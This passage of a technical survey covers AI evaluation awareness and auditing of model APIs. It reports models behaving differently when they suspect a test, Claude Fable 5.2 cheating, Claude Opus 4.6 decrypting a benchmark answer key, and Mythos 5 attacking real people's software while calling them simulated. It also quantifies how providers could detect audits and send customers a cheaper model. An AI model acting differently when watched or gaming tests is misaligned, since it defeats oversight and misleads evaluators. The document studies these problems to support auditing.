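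GPT-5.4 answered "benchmark" every time it was asked whether programming tasks from SWE-bench came from a benchmark or from real use. When asked whether the motive in the same transcripts was to get practical work done or to measure performance, it chose practical work every time. Both answers are defensible because SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects. The judges also disagreed about a business spreadsheet task whose instructions mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude and Gemini treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too.

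These high scores are less impressive next to the scores for real conversations. In the experiment with coding sessions, scores for genuine use averaged 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The two experiments used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that models asked to look for tests often see signs of them in genuine use too. Li and colleagues' real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any provider's traffic.

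Nguyen and colleagues examined a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, contrasting examples of testing and real use and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, and they classified new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. This linear probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for classifying prompts by length and 0.598 for counting special characters, so it had detected more than these surface features.

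The researchers tried all 80 layers of the model and chose the best one using the same data they used to report the result, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. The probe was then run on four collections of prompts designed to test for deception. It classed 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in three of them as test-like, but only 37% in the fourth, where the prompts were short and described realistic situations.

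### What models notice without being asked

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the results of direct questioning as an upper limit on awareness, provided that the model answers honestly. The model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Meta searched the reasoning of its Muse Spark model for signs that it suspected a test, and found them far more often on public benchmarks than on internal ones. The summary of Meta's report gives the rates as 19.8% of public samples and 2.0% of internal ones, but the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which are closer to the average of the individual results. Meta suggests that the training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or that the internal scenarios may have been more realistic.

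The gap also reflects the benchmarks' subject matter. The two versions of DeceptionBench, which puts the model under pressure to lie, had suspicion rates of nearly 36%, compared with an average of 8.6% on the other four public benchmarks. An instruction to lie would look like a test even to many readers who had never heard of DeceptionBench. The 8.6% average is still well above the internal figure, so publication probably matters too, though the comparison can't show how much.

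The highest published rate of a model considering whether it is being evaluated comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one AISI test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening.

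Considering the possibility of a test is different from concluding that there is one, and 96% is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for ordinary users. If the model also raised the possibility in 96% of customers' conversations, its doing so would not help distinguish tests from real use.

Claude Opus 4.6 went further by identifying the test it was taking and decrypting the answer key. It did this while searching the web for answers to BrowseComp questions, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The benchmark's designers had encrypted the answers, but this does little to stop a model that can find the file and run code.

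The effect on the score was small. Anthropic improved its checks for unintended solutions, including answers leaked onto the web, and revised the model's system card, the document that reports its test results. The checks flagged three more answers in the best single-agent run, and its score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. They flagged 11 answers for a team of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This suggests the model was good at BrowseComp and occasionally found a shortcut, but the effect could have been much larger on a test with fewer questions or more leaks.

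### From recognising a test to acting on it

Recognition distorts a score only if it changes the answer. Meta compared Muse Spark's results in samples where the model had voiced suspicion with those where it had not. Three of nine evaluations showed a statistically significant difference, and in all three the suspicious samples looked better:

| Evaluation | What it measures | Suspicion voiced | No suspicion voiced |
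|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declining to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Describing an image that isn't there | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Following instructions in the right order of priority | 87% | 82% |

The effect on overall scores is much smaller than these gaps. Muse Spark expressed suspicion in 8.5% of the AbstentionBench samples, so a 25-point difference in those samples raises the overall score by only about 2 points. The same calculation gives a little over 1 point for the missing images and about 0.3 points for IHEval. Suspicion that the model did not express could add to these figures.

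However, suspicion may not have caused the differences. A question that obviously lacks necessary information is easy to decline and also looks like a trick, so the same questions could prompt both good answers and suspicion. Meta calls the analysis preliminary for this kind of reason.

A better experiment changes what the model believes without changing the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57% to 53%.

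This is fairly strong evidence that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when someone tells it about a test, though it comes from a single task and peralice describes the work as very tentative. It doesn't show how often the model recognises a test by itself. One hint that it does is that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other purpose-built traps but exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark. If the model had simply become more honest, it should have improved on both.

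Anthropic has tried to measure how far awareness of a test shapes what a model does. An automated investigator reviews transcripts of behavioural tests using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the effect of awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which awareness is tied to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is reasonable, because readers can't correct the published results without that information.

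A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

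That last finding makes all the evidence from written reasoning harder to interpret. If a model can write that a situation is only a test while answering elsewhere that real people would suffer, "this is a test" may sometimes be an excuse for an action rather than the reason for it. The finding also shows that awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about a test, but Mythos 5 attacked people it described as simulated.

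### Why an inaccurate detector is enough

Tests make up a tiny share of a large provider's traffic, so even a good detector will be wrong most of the time when it flags a request. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 5,000 come from tests. Its detector catches 90% of the test requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That makes 4,500 correct flags and 499,750 false ones, so the share of flags that are right is

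$$\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 499{,}750} \approx 0.9\%.$$

This detector would be useless for blocking testers, because it would block more than a hundred customers for every test request. But a provider that wants to inflate its score loses very little from false alarms, because it still sends 95% of ordinary requests to the cheap configuration and keeps 95% of the savings it hoped for.

A detector this good would have an AUROC of about 0.98, assuming its scores for tests and for ordinary requests follow bell curves of equal width. No model that Li and colleagues tested came close. Under the same assumption, we can calculate what a weaker detector would have to do to catch 90% of tests. The last column uses the earlier example of a strong configuration that gets 80% of questions right and a cheap one that gets 70%.

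| AUROC | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Ordinary requests left on the cheap configuration | Gap between panel score and what users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5% | 95% | 8.5 points |
| 0.89 | 33% | 67% | 5.7 points |
| 0.83 | 47% | 53% | 4.3 points |

Even with the AUROC of 0.83 that Needham and colleagues reported in 2025, the detector would leave more than half of ordinary requests on the cheap configuration. The detector's errors would cost the provider nearly half of its savings, but the published score would still be more than 4 points too high.

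A provider can also use evidence beyond a request's text, and signals that are weak separately can be useful together. Suppose the odds that a request comes from a test start at about 1 to 2,000. If a certain format is 10 times as common among test requests as among ordinary ones, a certain timing pattern is 20 times as common, and the two are independent, the odds for a request with both rise to about 1 to 10. If the tester removes only the timing pattern, the odds fall to about 1 to 200.

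With a fixed public panel, the provider can look for the published wording and raise very few false alarms. If only one ordinary request in a million happens to match, it will wrongly flag about 10 customers a day. If it catches the same 4,500 test requests, more than 99% of its flags will be right, and practically every ordinary user will get the cheap configuration.

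## Testing from outside which model is being served

A tester who suspects that a provider is serving a different model from the one advertised can compare the service's answers with answers from the genuine model. This is inexpensive for open-weight models, and recent tests can often detect a swap even when it affects only one request in ten. But these tests all rely on answers to the tester's own prompts, so a provider that recognises those prompts can pass by answering them with the genuine model.

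### The auditor's problem

Cai and colleagues frame the audit as a choice between two hypotheses. As before, $P_{\text{spec}}$ describes the advertised model's answers and $P_{\text{actual}}$ the service's. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the data contradict it, is that the provider is honest:

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

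The alternative is that the two differ for at least some prompts. A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider, and auditors usually set it in advance at 5% or 1%. The test's power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one.

The null hypothesis is that the provider serves the advertised model on every prompt, but the auditor sees answers only to the prompts it sends. If the provider recognises all of those prompts and answers them with the advertised model, the power of the test equals its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 5% of honest providers will also flag this provider 5% of the time.

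A provider may recognise only some of the audit. Suppose it recognises each audit prompt with probability $r$ and gives everyone else a cheaper model with distribution $P_{\text{alt}}$. The auditor then sees the mixture

$$r\,P_{\text{spec}} + (1 - r)\,P_{\text{alt}}.$$

A provider that sent a random share $1 - r$ of all its requests to the cheaper model would produce the same mixture. Researchers have measured how well their tests detect random substitution, so their results also show how much of an audit a provider can recognise before each test fails. A test that detects 10% substitution should also detect a provider that recognises 90% of the audit's requests and sends nearly all of its customers' requests to the cheaper model.

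### Classifiers and benchmark scores

An auditor can try to identify a model by its style. The auditor collects answers from several known models, trains a classifier to predict which model wrote each answer, and then runs it on the service's answers. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, this method distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time.

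Training classifiers to tell models apart by their answers failed completely on quantised copies. Cai and colleagues compared four models with 8-bit versions of themselves, training four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version. The accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing gives 50%. With 1,000 held-out answers from each version, chance alone moves accuracy by about 1.1 points, so none of the 32 results is good evidence that a classifier had learned anything. When asked about themselves, the models usually named their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were reliable, and a hidden instruction often made them claim another identity.

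Benchmark scores were also too close to separate most of the copies. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the 8-bit versions of five models scored within 0.46 points of the originals. An auditor who drew questions at random and knew the original's true score exactly would need about 87,000 questions to detect a gap of 0.46 points with 80% power. Some gaps were larger, and Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics benchmark. Scores can also rise, as when the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B beat the original on GPQA.

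A provider can also blame a low score on the model's settings. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and a high temperature can lower accuracy. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, the auditor can't tell whether the setting or a different model lowered the score.

### Comparing two samples of text

Accuracy records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead compare the whole text of the answers in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

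Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. The best one they tried counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, a token being one of the short pieces into which a model divides text. If $p$ and $p'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, and $q$ and $q'$ are two of the service's answers to it, then

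$$\text{MMD} = E[k(p, p')] + E[k(q, q')] - 2E[k(p, q)].$$

Suppose two reference answers agree at 10 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 8. The MMD is 10 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero, apart from random variation.

A permutation test shows how large an MMD chance could produce. The auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that gave an MMD at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two models are the same.

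In simulations with about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with a hidden watermark in their text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then applied it to 31 services that nine companies sold in summer 2024, all based on Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services failed. Most of the audits cost well under a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers were unusually similar to one another, which different sampling settings could also cause.

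A pass proves little as well. All of Together AI's services passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper declares.)

Cai and colleagues then tested partial substitution by mixing answers from two 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. A provider could therefore give every customer the 8-bit copy and escape this test by recognising four in five of the auditor's requests and answering those with the original model. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy.

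### Log probabilities

If a service returns log probabilities, auditors can run the same text through their own copy of the model and compare the results. This is more sensitive than comparing text, because a small change in the weights alters the probabilities even when the model still picks the same word. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software check, able to detect quantisation and minor version changes.

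Log probabilities varied when Cai and colleagues ran the same weights on two kinds of processor and with two serving programs, so an auditor has to allow a margin when comparing them. Availability is a bigger problem. Of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities and none returned more than the top 20 for each token. A provider can also withdraw the feature at any time.

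In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues instead compared each service's log probabilities with its own earlier ones. This requires no copy of the weights, but it can show only that something has changed.

### A test that resembles ordinary use

The MMD test sends each prompt about 10 times, which few customers would do. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). They take the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and repeat them only on the auditor's own computer.

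For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model. It then scores every answer by how predictable the reference model finds it. At each position the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. The auditor then compares the service's answer with the $m$ reference answers to the same prompt. If $a$ of them have a lower score and $b$ have the same score, the service's answer gets the rank

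$$r = \frac{a + U b}{m},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 63 of the 100 reference answers score lower and none ties, $r$ is 0.63.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers, so the values of $r$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce too many values in some part of the range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness by sorting the $n$ values and comparing them with evenly spaced points:

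$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 1/2}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n},$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest value. A large $\omega^2$ leads the auditor to reject the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from zero to 100%. A useless test that flagged every provider 5% of the time would score 0.05. Against 4-bit copies, their test scored 0.39 for Gemma (the MMD test scored 0.21), 0.64 for Llama (0.63) and 0.59 for Mistral (0.50). Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it scored a useless 0.049, and the MMD test was hardly better. Their test worked best when the provider had secretly added instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules, scoring at least 0.86.

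Using single natural prompts removes one obvious sign of an audit, but the provider still sees the account and the timing. It could also look for wording from WildChat, which is public. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works and reroutes the prompts most likely to reveal what the provider is doing.

### Innocent causes of a difference

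Identical weights can produce different text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which varies with the hardware, the software and how many requests a server is handling together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness turned off and compared the answers with those from local copies of the same models, and none matched exactly.

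Small formatting errors can also distort a test's results. When Zhu and colleagues audited a service for Mistral 7B, the MMD test flagged it every time, while their own test flagged it only 19% of the time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

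More serious faults affect accuracy. Epoch AI got different scores for the same open-weight models from different providers, and it considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in benchmark results. Some providers set lower limits on answer length than they advertised. When requests reached Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason was lost, so all three levels of reasoning performed the same. Providers were noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the more established Qwen3, which suggests that new models, the ones outsiders most want to test, are served with bugs that providers later fix.

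Undisclosed settings and unannounced updates can also change the outputs an auditor sees. A provider may penalise repetition, rule out unlikely words or add its own standing instructions to every request. It may also replace the model between the auditor's first and second samples. A difference in outputs is therefore much stronger evidence of a change than of cheating.

### Allowing for honest variation

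Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build this variation into the null hypothesis. They count a provider as honest if its answers fit any of a set $C$ of legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, standing instructions and levels of precision:

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}} = P_c \quad \text{for some } c \text{ in } C.$$

Statisticians call this a composite null. A larger set protects more honest providers but gives a dishonest one more room to hide.

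Their test relies on a difference in pattern. An unusual setting shifts all of a service's answers a little, whereas occasional substitution produces a few answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model and calculates

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Here $s_t(T)$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it at temperature $T$. $H_t(T)$ and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens the model itself would produce at that position. A typical answer has a $z$ near zero.

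The auditor next chooses the temperature at which the $z$ values of the whole batch sum to roughly zero, which corrects for most of the shift that settings cause. It then counts the answers whose $z$ is above 3. For each configuration in $C$, the auditor finds the count that only 5% of simulated honest audits exceed, and it uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. In one of the main experiments the threshold was 7 answers out of 200, so 8 or more would flag the service.

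Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from real services. They classed 26 services selling Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it as honest, and the false-alarm rate on these never exceeded 0.069. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the probability of detecting the substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on the auditor's own processor.

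All three failures involved the closest substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model. The power was 0.33 and 0.42 in two of them. In the third, which used long answers from the developer's own platform, it was zero, and it reached only 0.07 when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. Adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution once Mei and colleagues calibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

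The test needs this tolerance to avoid false alarms. Qwen's developer penalises repeated words in its own service, and when Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of $C$, the test wrongly flagged that service in 26.9% of audits. But $C$ also includes low-precision copies, so a provider that saves money by quantising the claimed model, rather than replacing it, would usually pass. Services that advertised 4-bit weights failed at most 1.3% of the audits that used short answers.

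The evidence has two other limits. Mei and colleagues identified the honest services from their documentation and a short check of their settings, so nobody has verified that all 26 were honest. They also simulated the dishonest services by mixing in substitute answers at random. If a provider recognises audit queries equally randomly, the test's power of 0.69 against 10% substitution is also its power against a provider that recognises 90% of the queries and substitutes answers only to the rest. A provider that identified the auditor's account would recognise every query, so the test would receive no substitute answers to detect.

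### Audits of gateways

A gateway is a company that resells many developers' models through one API. It often doesn't run the models itself, so its customers have to trust both the gateway and the provider behind it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit in which the auditor requests random numbers or strings from a service. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as overusing certain digits or producing too few repeats. A classifier learns these biases from 179 features of the answers. The auditor then counts the service's "tells", answers that would be unusual for the claimed model.

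IRIS also estimates in advance how many requests an audit needs. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to a substitute, whose answers are tells with probability $q$, and that the genuine model almost never produces one. The probability of seeing no tell in $m$ requests is $(1 - \varepsilon q)^m$. To keep it below $\delta$, the auditor needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

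requests. If $q$ is one half and $\delta$ is 5%, that makes 60 requests for a substitution rate of 10%, and 600 for 1%. When the two models' answers overlap heavily, the cost rises with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead, so catching a rate one tenth as high takes 100 times as many requests. A provider that improves its recognition of an audit from 90% to 99% imposes the same increases.

Zhang and colleagues report that IRIS has a mean power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017 with 80 requests and 30% substitution. The mean power covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that differ clearly enough. If IRIS never detected substitution in the other 54, many of which are closely related models, the mean over all pairs would be about 0.68. IRIS also found differences within 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to quantisation and low-level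 software. This shows that the audit is sensitive, but if almost any two providers differ, a difference is weak evidence of dishonesty.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. They put 55 questions to 24 models through the developers' official APIs, 12 times each, and trained a classifier for each model on features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. They then sent the same questions to the gateways. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of the answers from the official API as GPT-5's. Of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, one matched that figure and three were below 50%, the lowest at 13%.

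Lin and colleagues say only that these gateways may have switched models, since they couldn't see inside them. Still, hardware noise is an unlikely explanation for a figure of 13%. The questions included 25 from a well-known mathematics competition and GPQA, all in one unusual format, so a gateway's operator could easily have detected them. The gateways with the worst results evidently didn't use the genuine model even for these questions, so any cheating affected testers as well as customers.

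### Whether the audit goes unnoticed

All these tests assume that the provider doesn't single out the auditor's requests, though some do more than others to make that likely.

| Test | Reference it needs | What could reveal the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Answers from each candidate model | Thousands of prompts, often from a public collection |
| Benchmark scores | A trusted score | Published questions |
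| MMD test | Weights, or earlier answers from the service | The same prompts about 10 times each |
| Log probabilities | Weights, or earlier values from the service | Requests for log probabilities |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Weights | Account and timing, and wording if the prompts are public |
| API-TAIL | Weights | Account and timing, and wording if the prompts are public |
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted service | Repeated requests for random strings |
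| GateScope | Answers from the developer's API | Fixed questions and an unusual answer format |

Zhang and colleagues checked IRIS with reworded prompts and with gateways whose operators know about its prompts, but their main results assume that the gateway reroutes requests at random. They also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's signature, a technique that could defeat a known identity test without any rerouting.

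Recognising an audit can only help a provider pass it, so the possibility of recognition doesn't weaken the evidence from a failed audit. The 11 Llama services that failed in 2024 gave the auditors text that differed from the output of Meta's weights. The providers of the 20 that passed may have served Meta's weights faithfully, served something too similar for the test to tell apart, or recognised the test, and a pass doesn't show which.

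### What querying cannot prove

Cryptography limits what any test of this kind can prove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could hide a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

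"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that someone can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient tester who can only send inputs and read outputs will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor uses a digital signature. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it misbehaves only if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the key.

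Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of network, even a tester with the full weights and training data can't detect a backdoor. The proof needs more specific assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that this guarantee of secrecy is strictly stronger than one against testers without the weights, since a tester with the weights can also do everything they can.

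No practical number of queries can therefore prove that a service matches the claimed model on every prompt, which is the auditor's null hypothesis. Testers may still be able to catch benchmark evasion. An undetectable trigger has to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, only someone with the key can produce it, and honest testers don't put secret signatures in their questions. A provider that evades benchmarks gives the cheaper model to nearly all its ordinary traffic, so testers have a chance to catch it whenever it fails to recognise one of their prompts.

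A later result is more encouraging for testers who have the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. Because training on those examples teaches a model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through other routes, such as the random numbers used in training. The result offers little help to someone testing an API, who has neither the weights nor a supply of labelled triggers.

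### Closed-weight models

A tester can't run a reference copy of a closed-weight model. This rules out the rank-based test and API-TAIL, because both score answers with the model's own probabilities. If a gateway sells the model, the tester can use the developer's official API as the reference instead, as Lin and colleagues did. This works only if the developer treats the tester's requests like anyone else's. If the developer recognises them and answers with a stronger configuration, a gateway that honestly passes on what ordinary customers get will wrongly appear to be cheating.

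When a developer serves its own closed model, the null hypothesis becomes vague. "Llama 3 70B" refers to a file that anyone can inspect, whereas a closed model's name refers to whatever the developer is serving under it that day. Gao, Liang and Guestrin suggest using an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, which can show that the service has changed. But if the provider has treated testers differently from the start, the earlier sample also came from the configuration used for testers, and the comparison will show no change.

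Unless the provider agrees to prove which model it is running, for instance with special hardware, the tester can only compare the service's answers to two sets of questions, one that the provider probably recognises and one that it probably doesn't. The tester then checks whether the answers differ by more than the differences between the questions would explain.

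## Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The simplest version of that comparison gives a model some well-known public questions and some new ones of the same kind, and checks whether it does worse on the new ones. The tester doesn't need a copy of the model, so this works on any service that answers questions. If the two sets are equally hard, an uncontaminated model from an honest provider should score about the same on both. But a gap can come from contamination, conditional treatment or harder new questions, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

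### GSM1k, a matched copy of a public test

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became the standard test of simple mathematical reasoning. Many researchers suspected that models had memorised parts of it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a new set of problems that people wrote without help from language models, at a cost of about $180,000.

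Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality check. Because large numbers are harder for models, the researchers dropped another 170 problems to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

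GSM8K and GSM1k seem to be well matched. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models, so the most useful check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models whose training data predated GSM8K. Each scored about the same on both sets.

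The largest drop on the new questions was 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, though Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, still solved more than half of GSM1k. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did better on the new set.

Memorisation explains only part of the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model trained specifically for mathematics had one of the largest gaps even though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit a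 benchmark by training on similar questions or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

The results for closed-weight models also give some evidence against conditional treatment, but the test could have missed it. A provider that gave GSM8K questions to a better model should have done worse on GSM1k. However, the researchers followed the usual practice of putting five worked examples from GSM8K's public training questions before every question, old or new, so a provider searching for GSM8K's wording would have recognised both sets and treated them alike. The researchers found the same general pattern with examples from elsewhere, which strengthens the evidence, but a tester who wants to catch a provider this way should keep all published text out of the new requests.

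### How much contamination can add

Deliberately training on the test questions can raise a score by far more than 8 points. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, using HELM-lite, a public collection of ten benchmarks. They trained an older language model, a version of BART with only 69 million weights, on the test questions of nine of the ten. It beat the best model on the leaderboard in all nine.

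| Benchmark | Best model on the leaderboard, May 2025 | Small model trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA, left out of training | 97.2% | 0% |

The score of zero slightly exaggerates the contrast. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the small model presumably wasn't giving answers in the right form. Still, a reader who saw only the first three rows wouldn't guess that the model was useless.

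The effect of accidental contamination depends on how many copies of the test set are in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch and mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training data. Scores hardly changed with 10 copies or fewer, but jumped at around 100 copies.

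The models had learned only the text. When the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, the models solved at most 0.04% of them. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination. The drop was largest for long solutions, because the model had more chances to stray from the memorised text. Extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect of memorisation.

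These models were far too small to solve competition mathematics, so they could only answer from memory. A much stronger model that has seen a question can often work out the answer to a new version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the lack of gaps among the leading models, and they point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one. Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. So although a small gap is good evidence that a model can solve the new questions, it is weak evidence that the model never saw the old ones.

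### SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial tasks

Grade-school arithmetic is now too easy to separate the best models. The most useful recent comparison comes from *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), where models have to fix or extend real software. Its 1,865 tasks are split into three parts. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, and the 276 commercial tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes scores for the commercial tasks but not the tasks themselves. It is keeping the remaining 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, for future checks on overfitting.

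Four models have scores on both the public and commercial tasks with the same agent software, the program that lets a model read files and run commands. The public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and the coding-tool company Morph recorded the commercial scores in September 2026. The margins are 95% intervals, and the margin on each gap combines the margins on the two scores.

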